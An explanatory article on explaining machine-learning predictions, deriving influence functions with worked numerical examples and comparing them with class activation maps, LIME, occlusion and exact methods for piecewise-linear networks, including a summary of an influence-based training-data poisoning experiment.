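# Influence functions and other ways to explain a machine-learning model's predictions

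## What it means to explain a prediction

In machine learning, an influence function estimates how a trained model's prediction would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks. There are many other ways to explain what a model does. Some mark the parts of a photograph that counted toward a label, some fit a simpler model and interpret that instead, and a few build the explanation into the model from the start. To compare them, we need a few terms from machine learning and a clear sense of what "explain" means.

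### How a model learns

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and large neural networks have billions of them. The model takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a sheep. Each training point is an example paired with the right answer, and a loss function measures how far the model's output is from that answer. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all training points.

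Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, work through a case small enough to do by hand. With simple numbers put in, it goes like this. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so it has two parameters. The right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, but there are only three training points: (1, 0) with answer 1, (2, 0) with answer 2, and (0, 1) with answer 1. Take half the squared error as the loss, and add half the sum of the squared parameters, a common penalty that keeps parameters small. The total to minimise is

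$$\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(2w_1-2)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

(Dividing by three to get an average would leave the lowest point where it is.)

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is how fast the total rises as that parameter increases. Here the gradient is $(6w_1-5,\; 2w_2-1)$. If both parameters start at zero, the slopes are −5 and −1, so raising either parameter lowers the total. Training keeps adjusting the parameters to lower the total until both slopes are zero, at $w_1 = 5/6$ and $w_2 = 1/2$.

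The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change and so how sharply the surface curves. Here it has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The surface curves three times as sharply along $w_1$ because two training points constrain that parameter and only one constrains $w_2$. This difference matters when a training point is removed. Retraining without (1, 0) moves $w_1$ only from 0.83 to 0.80. Retraining without (0, 1) lowers $w_2$ from 0.5 to 0 and the prediction for a new input (0, 2) from 1 to 0, so that prediction depended entirely on one training point. An influence function estimates such effects from the gradients and the Hessian, without retraining.

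The surface in this example is convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes a loss of that shape. But a neural network's loss is non-convex, with many valleys and with places where the surface curves up in one direction and down in another, and training often stops before reaching a minimum. When Koh and Liang trained a small image network for 500,000 steps, it still had not converged, and they had to add a small positive number to the Hessian's diagonal (damping) before they could invert it safely.

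### The questions inside "why"

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on philosophy and psychology, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" is ambiguous. With predictions the ambiguity is a practical matter. Someone who wants to know why a model labelled a photograph as it did may mean any of these:

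- Which parts of the photograph mattered?
- Which training points mattered?
- By what steps did the network get from the pixels to the label?
- What label would a slightly different photograph have received?

*Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study with 20 design practitioners at IBM, maps explanation methods to the user questions they answer. Scores for the parts of an input answer "why", for instance, while a search for the features whose change would alter the prediction also answers "why not" and "how to be that". One interviewee, who worked on a supply-chain tool, said that a user can do nothing if a delivery will be late because of the weather, but that a quick phone call may fix the problem if the cause is small.

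Bacha and George built a case in which the answers differ. They pasted a red square into the bottom right corner of the sheep photographs, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network came to rely on the square, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows.

For one such sheep they first tried Grad-CAM, a widely used method that highlights the regions of an image that most raise the score of a chosen class. It highlighted mainly the sheep. A developer could study that map for a long time and learn nothing about red squares, since the image contains none. The training data gave a more useful answer: the most influential training images were sheep with the square, and a pixel-by-pixel map of those images picked out the square itself. (The score here was the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the training image and the test image, a cheaper relative of the influence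 function.)

Bacha and George address the question about a different photograph in a separate experiment, where they added the square to training photographs of dogs. They then pasted it onto test photographs of ships. The network labelled more of these ships as dogs when a larger share of the dog photographs had carried the square in training. Explaining the steps would require looking inside the network to find, for example, units that respond to a red corner and raise the score for "sheep". Bacha and George do not attempt this for the misread sheep.

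The case does favour explanations based on training data, because the cause of the error was missing from the test image. When the cause is in the image, a map of the parts that influenced the prediction can be enough to explain the error. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky on snow as a wolf, and an explanation of that prediction highlighted the snow.

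Influence functions proper have had mixed results on misclassified images. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the ten training images with the most harmful scores for one misread handwritten digit all had deliberately wrong labels. For a medical scan, three of the top ten did. The researchers count the three wrong labels as a signal, but a fifth of the training labels were wrong, so ten images picked at random would include three or more wrong labels about a third of the time.

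All these explanations are local. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) calls an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it covers the model's logic as a whole. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reserves "attribution" for splitting one prediction into contributions from its input features, and uses "explanation" as the broader term. In "training data attribution", the word means crediting a prediction to training points instead of input features.

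### Two ways to sort the methods

*Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) classifies explanation methods along three dimensions, two of which are enough to separate influence functions from most other methods. One is what the explanation consists of: the importance of features, the model's responses to chosen examples, the path by which the model reaches its output, or the effect of the training data. Another is which models the method works on: any model, only differentiable models (those with gradients), or only a specific architecture. Influence functions score training data and need a differentiable model. Of the nineteen families of methods in the survey, only one other has that combination, a group of studies on memorised and unusual training examples.

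The remaining dimension is the relation between the method and the model, and it has four values.

A *closed-form* method uses an explicit formula to compute the explanation from the trained model. Class activation mapping, for example, uses only numbers from the model's own computation. The last layers of some image networks contain a set of maps, each showing where in the image a certain visual pattern occurs, and the network has a weight for each combination of pattern and class. Multiplying each map by its weight for "sheep" and adding the results shows where in the image the evidence for a sheep lies.

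A *dependence* method runs new operations on the trained model. In occlusion, for example, the user covers one patch of an image with a grey square, runs the model again, records how much the prediction changes, and repeats this across the image.

In a *composition* method, the explanation is a component of the model, usually one learned in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built its language model Steerling-8B this way. Just before the output, a module represents the network's internal state through human-readable concepts from a library of over 33,000. The score of each possible next word then splits exactly into contributions from those concepts and a remainder.

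A *proxy* method produces a simpler model that imitates the original, and people read the simpler one. Ribeiro and colleagues' method LIME, which produced the husky explanation, greys out random patches of the photograph, records the model's output each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original photograph. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Occlusion also greys out patches, but it reports the original model's outputs directly, while LIME relies on a linear model that may fit them badly.

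The borders between these classes are loose. Li and colleagues themselves enter influence functions as "closed-form or dependence".

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) divide the field differently in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They sort methods by what receives the credit (input features, training data, or internal components such as neurons and layers) and then by technique (perturbation, gradients, or linear approximation). Influence functions use gradients to credit training data. Leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training point and trains again, also credits training data but uses perturbation. Occlusion uses the same technique, because it too deletes something and measures the change. Datamodels, the training-data counterpart of LIME, fit a linear model that predicts an output from the list of training points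 included.

Zhang and colleagues argue from these parallels that the three kinds of attribution share their core techniques, although separate communities have mostly studied them in isolation and use different terms for similar concepts. They think a unified view would help research on all three. Sorting methods by Li and colleagues' relations hides these similarities. However, the newer scheme has no category for explanations that designers build in during training, and it puts less emphasis on whether people are examining the model itself or a substitute.

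### Faithfulness

An explanation can be easy to follow but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. To separate the two, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because they would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. A judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending could be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with none.

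A fully accurate explanation of a network would be too long for anyone to use. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that a perfectly complete account always exists, which is the list of all the network's parameters and operations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations for a single image. Any explanation that people can read therefore leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as a strict pass or fail.

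Measuring the degree is harder. A method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same output after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates this minimum test. Beyond it, measures can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

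Two of those measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same explanations differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model scores film reviews for negativity. It adds 0.5 if a review contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and 0.4 if it contains "overlong", so a review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation picks out "awful" and another picks out "overlong". Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the chosen word is kept, so "awful" ranks higher, with 0.5 to 0.4. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the chosen word is deleted. By that measure "overlong" ranks higher, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.4, while deleting "awful" changes nothing as long as "dreadful" is still there. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that whoever picks a measure has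 to justify it by how the explanation will be used.

Both measures change the input and hold the model fixed, so neither can check an influence score, which estimates the effect of removing a training point. The direct check is to remove the point, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in the test point's loss with the predicted change.

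## Explaining a prediction by its training data

Retraining a model without each training point in turn would show how much each point matters, but this is usually impractical. Koh and Liang trained a fairly simple digit classifier on 55,000 images, so testing every image this way would have taken 55,000 more training runs. An influence function estimates the results of those runs from the already trained model.

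Methods such as LIME and occlusion take the trained model as given. They can show that a classifier relied on snow, but not how it came to do so, because that depends on the photographs it learned from. Koh and Liang use this gap to motivate influence functions, asking "How can we explain where the model came from?" They make the question precise by asking how the prediction would change if one training point were missing or had slightly different values.

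Besides its training data, a model depends on its architecture, its loss function and the settings of its training algorithm, all of which an influence function holds fixed.

### Origins in statistics

The statisticians who developed the idea wanted to know how much an estimate, such as a mean or a regression line, depends on a few observations. This was a practical concern because, according to Hampel's *Robust statistics* (2001), gross errors typically make up 1 to 10 percent of routine scientific data, and a single outlier can completely spoil a least-squares analysis if it is distant enough.

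*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) had supplied a tool for this problem decades earlier. The paper treats an estimator as a function that takes a distribution of data and returns a number. The influence curve is essentially the first derivative of that function, and it describes how the estimate responds as the distribution shifts slightly toward one chosen value.

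In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memo, Jaeckel (1972) reached a similar derivative in a different way. The ordinary jackknife omits each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate, and uses the spread of the results to estimate variance and bias. Omitting an observation amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead gave the observation slightly less weight than the others and studied the limit as the difference approached zero. The memo's several examples include the modern formula for a model with a single parameter.

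*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measures the influence of a data point by how far the fitted coefficients move when it is deleted. One example relates total employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but deleting it had little effect compared with deleting 1951 or 1962. A search for outliers alone would have missed the most influential year, 1951, which Cook notes was the first full year of the Korean War.

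Cook and Weisberg warned in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980) that a fitted model may reflect the unusual features of a few cases more than the overall relationships between the variables. Their data had 24 observations, and their model had 10 parameters. Koh and Liang cite this paper as the source of their technique.

Cook (1986) objected to basing such diagnostics on Hampel's curve because it relies on a function of the true distribution behind the data, and suspected that it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for studying the weights of individual cases. The derivation that Koh and Liang use avoids this difficulty because it needs no distribution. It treats the training set as a fixed list and differentiates with respect to the weight of one example.

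### Deriving the formula

Write the training points as $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on point $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The average training loss is

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta),$$

where $L$ includes any penalty on large parameters. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R$. All gradients here are with respect to $\theta$.

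**Upweight a point.** Choose one training point $z$ and raise its weight by a small amount $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\}.$$

The aim is to find how fast $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ moves as $\epsilon$ leaves zero.

**Write the optimality condition.** At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

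**Expand it.** Let $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ be the change in the parameters. When $\epsilon$ is small, $\Delta$ is small too, and each gradient at the new parameters is roughly its value at the old ones plus its rate of change times $\Delta$:

$$\big[\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big]+\big[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta\approx0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. This step assumes that the loss is twice differentiable. Some common losses have kinks where they are not, so Koh and Liang replace them with smoothed versions.

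The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero if the original training reached a minimum, but not if training stopped early. Koh and Liang show that, near a minimum, the term adds approximately the same shift to the parameters whichever training point one upweights, so the formula still captures the effect specific to $z$.

**Solve for the change.** This requires inverting a matrix, so the derivation assumes that $H$ is positive definite, which means that the training loss curves upward in every direction at $\hat\theta$. Then

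$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\big[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\big]^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The last approximation ignores the effect of the new weight on the Hessian, because for tiny $\epsilon$ that effect contributes only terms of order $\epsilon^2$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting it shrink to zero gives the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

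$$\mathcal I_{\text{params}}(z)=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each point has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. The predicted change in the parameters is therefore $-\frac1n\mathcal I_{\text{params}}(z)$, or $\frac1nH^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

**Apply the chain rule.** To find the effect on the loss at a test point $z_{\text{test}}$, multiply the gradient of that loss by the rate at which the parameters move:

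$$\mathcal I_{\text{loss}}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Only the last factor depends on the training point, so for a given test point one can compute $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once and reuse it for the whole training set. One can also approximate this vector without forming the Hessian.

Koh and Liang describe the derivation as standard but not fully rigorous. It is exact in the limit of a tiny change in weight, but removing a point changes the weight by a fixed amount. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives explicit error bounds for the same linear approximation on finite datasets. Its results hold whether one treats the data as random or fixed.

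### Helpful and harmful points

The sign of $\mathcal I_{\text{loss}}$ describes the effect of *adding* weight to a training point. If it is negative, the added weight lowers the test loss, so the point helps with that prediction and removing it should make the prediction worse. A positive value means the point harms the prediction. Koh and Liang often plot $-\mathcal I_{\text{loss}}$, which puts the most helpful points at the top. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) defines influence as the effect of dropping a point, which reverses every sign. Comparing scores from different papers or software therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

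A model consisting of a single number $\theta$ shows how the formula behaves. The training points are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a point $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=4$. The slope of the loss on a point $x$ is $\theta-x$, which at $\hat\theta$ is $-6$ for the point 10. The second derivative is 1 for every point, so $H=1$.

The influence of 10 on the estimate is $-1\times(-6)=6$. Removing it means setting $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$, so the formula predicts a change of $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, so the true change is $-2$.

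For a test value of 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(4-1)^2=4.5$, with a slope of 3. The influence of 10 on this loss is $-3\times1\times(-6)=18$, which makes 10 a harmful point, and the predicted effect of removing it is $-18/4=-4.5$. Retraining without 10 gives a loss of $\tfrac12(2-1)^2=0.5$, an actual change of $-4.0$. The same calculation for the other points gives this table.

| Point removed | Change in estimate, predicted | Change in estimate, retrained | Change in test loss, predicted | Change in test loss, retrained |
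|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The predictions all have the right sign and put the points in the right order. Each column of predictions adds up to zero because the gradients add up to zero at a minimum. Giving every point the same extra weight would not change the estimate, so a score describes a point's effect relative to the rest of the training set.

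A training point is harmful only with respect to a particular test point. For a test value of 9, 10 is the only helpful one of the four training points. A harmful score also doesn't mean that the data are wrong. Hampel's 2001 overview gives the example of a survey marker that suddenly seems to have moved. This may be a measurement error, or the ground may have shifted, in which case the outlier is the most important observation in the sample.

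### Where the errors come from

The predicted estimate moves too little because the formula keeps the old Hessian. The point 10 contributes a quarter of the curvature, so removing it leaves $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$. Dividing the predicted change of $-1.5$ by $\tfrac34$ gives exactly $-2$. In this example, the estimate follows the curve $4+6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ as the weight changes, and the influence function follows the tangent to that curve at $\epsilon=0$. Adding the next term of the expansion would bring the predicted change to $-1.875$, and one more would bring it to about $-1.97$.

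The formula's prediction of the change in test loss has a second source of error. The slope of the loss is 3 at the old estimate and falls as the estimate approaches the test value, but the formula treats it as constant. When 10 is removed, using the true parameter change of $-2$ would predict a drop of 6 in the loss, while the true drop is 4. The formula also underestimates the parameter change, so it predicts a drop of only 4.5, and the two errors partly cancel. When 1 is removed, the errors add up, and the formula predicts a rise of 2.25 while the true rise is 3.5.

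All four points here have the same share of the curvature, so the formula underestimates every change in the mean by the same factor. In general, the factor varies between points. In the earlier three-point model with parameters $w_1$ and $w_2$, the formula predicts that removing (1, 0) lowers $w_1$ by 0.028, close to the true 0.033. The underestimate is worst for (0, 1), the point that matters most. The formula predicts that removing it lowers $w_2$ by 0.25, only half the true 0.5.

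Cook's 1977 paper gives an exact correction for least-squares regression. The effect of deleting an observation is the first-order estimate divided by $1-v$, where $v$ is the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when few other observations constrain the fit in the same direction. In the four-number example, $v=\tfrac14$. Rubinstein and Hopkins extend the correction to a wider class of models, including logistic regression, where the rescaled estimate is close but not exact. With many more training points than parameters, the leverages are usually tiny, so the correction hardly matters. When there are as many parameters as training points, removing one point can change the Hessian substantially.

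### Why influence differs from similarity

A simpler way to find relevant training data would be to pick the training points that most resemble the test point. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, shows why this gives different answers. Label the two classes $1$ and $-1$, and let the probability of label $y$ for input $x$ be $\sigma(y\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The influence of a training point $(x,y)$ on the loss at $(x_{\text{test}},y_{\text{test}})$ is then

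$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\cdot\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})\cdot\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\cdot x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x.$$

If all inputs have the same norm, the nearest neighbours of a test point are the training points with the largest dot product $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$. The influence formula adds two things that depend on training.

One factor in a training point's influence is $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$, the probability the model gives to the wrong label for that point. If the model gives 99 percent to the correct label, the factor is 0.01. If it gives only 10 percent, the factor is 0.9, ninety times as large. A near-copy of the test image may therefore have almost no influence if the model classifies it correctly with high confidence, while an outlier or a mislabelled example can have a large influence.

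The other is the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If the training data vary a lot in some direction, moving the parameters that way would raise the loss on many points, so a single point can shift them only slightly. It can shift them further in directions where the data vary little.

The inverse Hessian can even reverse the sign of the plain product. Suppose images have two pixels that are usually bright or dark together, so that the training loss has a curvature of 0.9 along the direction (1, 1) and only 0.1 along (1, −1). A test image (3, 1) and a training image (1, 3) have a plain product of 6, which suggests that they are alike. The test image is the sum of a shared part and a difference, 2(1, 1) + (1, −1), and the training image is 2(1, 1) − (1, −1). The shared parts contribute 8 to the plain product, and the differences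 contribute −2. The inverse Hessian divides these contributions by the curvatures, giving about 8.9 and −20, for a total of about −11.1. If the two images have the same label, the training image is harmful.

Koh and Liang found the same effect in real images. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influences on one test image of a 7, first with the full formula and then with parts of it missing. Without the wrong-label factor, many training points that should have scored close to zero appeared highly influential. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the plain product of two images is always positive or zero. According to the full formula, many of the harmful training images were themselves 7s. They were so different from the test image, as measured by the model,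 that training on them made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. Other test images gave similar results.

### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang also used influence to compare two models that give the same answer for different reasons. They trained two classifiers on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3, a deep image network, with every layer frozen except the last, which amounts to logistic regression on the features the network had already learned. The other was a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, which compares images by a similarity score that falls as the distance between their pixel values grows. They then chose a test image of a fish that both models classified correctly.

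In the SVM, a training image's influence fell as its pixel distance from the test image grew, and distant images had almost none. Nearby images of fish were mostly helpful and nearby images of dogs mostly harmful, so the model behaved much like a nearest-neighbour method.

For Inception, influence had much less to do with pixel distance, and both dogs and fish could be helpful or harmful. Some of the most helpful training images were dogs. This is possible because opposite labels reverse the sign of the logistic formula. A dog image pushes the model toward "fish" if its features, adjusted by the inverse Hessian, point away from those of the test fish. Koh and Liang concluded from the two most helpful images for each model that Inception had picked up the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the SVM had matched images superficially.

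Accuracy on this image could not have distinguished the two models, so the comparison supports the claim that examining training data provides extra information. But the detailed results cover only one test image, and the remark about clownfish is a human interpretation of a few pictures. The scores also cover only the last layer of Inception, so they leave out the influence of the other images on which the network had earlier learned the features that make a clownfish recognisable. The sizes of the scores may also be inaccurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins reused the dog and fish data, with 2,048 features for 1,800 training images, and found that the standard formula underestimated the effect of removing groups of images unless a strong penalty kept the parameters small.

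### Changing a training point instead of removing it

The counterfactual can also concern a training point with different contents. Replace $z=(x,y)$ by $z_\delta=(x+\delta,y)$. In terms of weights, this moves weight $1/n$ from the old point to the new one, so the predicted change in the parameters is the difference between two influences:

$$-\frac1nH^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z_\delta,\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

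The change $\delta$ does not have to be small, because the formula varies only the weights continuously and changes the contents in a single step. The change could be a swapped word in a sentence or a different label. In the four-number example, replacing 10 with 2 gives a predicted change of $-2$ in the mean. This is exactly right because the replacement has the same curvature as the original, so the Hessian stays the same and the error from removing a point does not arise.

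For inputs such as pixel values, a small $\delta$ allows a further step. The difference between the two gradients is then roughly $[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta$. The matrix in brackets is a mixed derivative: it records how the gradient with respect to each parameter changes as each part of the training input changes. The predicted change in the test loss becomes

$$-\frac1n\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta.$$

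The numbers that multiply $\delta$ give one score for each part of the training input, so the formula can show which pixels of a training image matter for a particular test prediction. It combines feature attribution with training data attribution. Koh and Liang leave out the factor $1/n$ when they first define this influence and include it later, but this does not affect which pixels matter most.

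An attacker can also use influence functions to find the changes to a training image that would do the most damage. Koh and Liang tried this on the dog and fish network. They nudged the pixels of a training image in the direction that most increased the loss on a chosen test image, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times. They kept the changes so small that the altered image was identical to the original once its pixel values were rounded to the usual 8 bits. They altered the training set separately for each test image. The network had originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of those 591, or 57 percent. Altering two flipped 77 percent, and altering ten flipped all but one.

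Koh and Liang retrained the model after every step, so these flips are real effects of the altered data, not estimates from the formula. They expect the attack to be harder with more training data, since it works by making the model overfit in a direction where the training images vary little. The attack changed the pixels by less than 1 percent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but it changed the features in the network's last feature layer by about as much as the corresponding distance between features. Checking the features might therefore detect an attack that nobody could see in the images.

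## Explaining a prediction by a formula from the trained model

An influence function gives a local approximation, and the small examples show that it can miss half the effect of removing a training point. Some other explanations are exact. A trained network computes its output by a known sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. For certain architectures, one can rearrange the formula for the output to show how much each part of the input, or each training point, contributed to it.

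The main argument for closed-form methods is that they avoid sampling and fitting errors. LIME estimates its coefficients by fitting a linear model to predictions on randomly altered copies of an input, so the coefficients depend on which copies it drew and how well the linear model fits. A closed-form method only rearranges the trained model's equation, so everyone who applies it to the same model and input gets the same numbers.

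### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived the class activation map from the last layers of an image network. Let $a_k(p)$ be the value at position $p$ of the feature map for visual pattern $k$. The next layer, global average pooling, reduces each map to its average. Apart from a constant factor, that average is the sum $\sum_p a_k(p)$. The final layer multiplies these numbers by the weights $w_{ck}$ for class $c$ and adds them up. Changing the order of the two sums gives

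$$S_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\sum_p a_k(p)=\sum_p M_c(p),\qquad\text{where}\qquad M_c(p)=\sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k(p).$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map, and its values add up to the class score $S_c$. Suppose a network has only two feature maps, one for wool and one for grass, each with four positions. The weights for "sheep" are 0.5 on wool and 0.25 on grass, and the weights for "cow" are 0.1 on wool and 0.5 on grass.

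| Position | Wool | Grass | Map for "sheep" | Map for "cow" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.40 | +1.60 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | −0.75 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.60 | +1.40 |

The bottom right position adds 0.75 to the score for "sheep", so it shows up on the map for "sheep". But it adds twice as much to the score for "cow", so it favors "cow" over "sheep". To learn why one label scored higher than another, a user has to subtract one map from the other.

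The derivation works only if a single linear layer follows the pooling, because the order of the sums can't be swapped across a nonlinear step. Zhou and colleagues also set the final layer's constant term to zero, because it had little or no effect on classification accuracy. Many networks of the time did not have this structure, so the researchers rebuilt three of them and trained them further on 1.3 million images. The share of images whose top label was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent for VGGnet and from 31.9 to 35.0 percent for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and adding two layers brought it down to 44.9 percent. If a network already in use lacks the right structure, the map therefore explains a rebuilt and usually slightly worse version of it.

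Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest bright region and checking whether it enclosed the object. With five guesses per image, their best version, which was trained without boxes, failed on 37.1 percent of test images. AlexNet, which was trained with boxes, failed on 34.2 percent. This shows that the network had learned where objects are, but it doesn't test whether the maps are faithful to the model. If a classifier relies on the snow in a photo of a husky, a faithful map should highlight the snow and miss the dog.

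The map is exact only with respect to the last feature maps. In the rebuilt networks, these had 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 positions. Each position responds to a larger patch of the image, and the formula does not show what in the patch produced the response.

### Networks made of linear pieces

For some networks, an exact formula reaches all the way back to the input. Many use ReLU as their only nonlinear step between layers. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so for a given input each hidden unit is either on or off. Once one knows which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a score $s$:

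$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2),\qquad s=3h_1-h_2.$$

At the input (2, 1) both units are on, so $s=3(x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2-2)=2x_1-4x_2+2$. The same equation holds for every other input that turns both units on. Where only the first unit is on, the score is $3x_1-3x_2$, and where only the second is on, it is $-x_1-x_2+2$. Raising $x_1$ therefore raises the score where the first unit is on and lowers it where only the second is on.

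*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proved that inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides (a convex polytope). Their method, OpenBox, removes the contributions of the units that are off and multiplies the remaining weight matrices together, which gives the exact coefficients for the region. It also gives the inequalities that bound the region, so it can explain why an input belongs there.

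An experiment compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each of two clothing tasks. For coats and pullovers, the predictions of LIME's linear models differed greatly from the network's, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, which its method guarantees.

A network with $N$ such units has at most $2^N$ regions. One of Chu and colleagues' networks had 22 hidden units, which allows about 4.2 million regions, but they counted only 266. For the two clothing networks, with 10 hidden units each, they counted 78 and 23 out of a possible 1,024. But these networks are tiny, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units.

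### Recovering the coefficients through an API

OpenBox needs the network's parameters, which companies often keep secret. Users may only be able to send inputs to an API, an interface that returns the model's outputs. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, showed that class probabilities are enough. Within a region, the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities is a linear function of the input:

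$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}=D^\top x+B.$$

With $d$ input features there are $d+1$ unknowns, and each query gives one equation. Suppose $s$ in the two-input network is this log ratio. Queries at (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1) return 2, 2.2 and 1.6, and solving the three equations gives the coefficients 2 and −4 and the constant 2.

The solution would be wrong if one of the points lay in a different region, so the method needs a further query to check it. At (2.1, 1.1), the solution and the network both give 1.8. At (2, 2.2), where the first unit is off, the solution gives −2.8 but the network gives −2.2.

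Cong and colleagues' method, OpenAPI, draws $d+1$ random points from a cube around the input. Together with the input, they give $d+2$ equations, one more than needed to solve for the unknowns. If no solution satisfies all the equations, OpenAPI halves the size of the cube and draws again. If one does, it is correct with probability 1, because a random point from a region with different coefficients would fit only if it fell exactly on one particular plane. So OpenAPI samples inputs but doesn't average over them, and any sample that passes the check gives the same answer.

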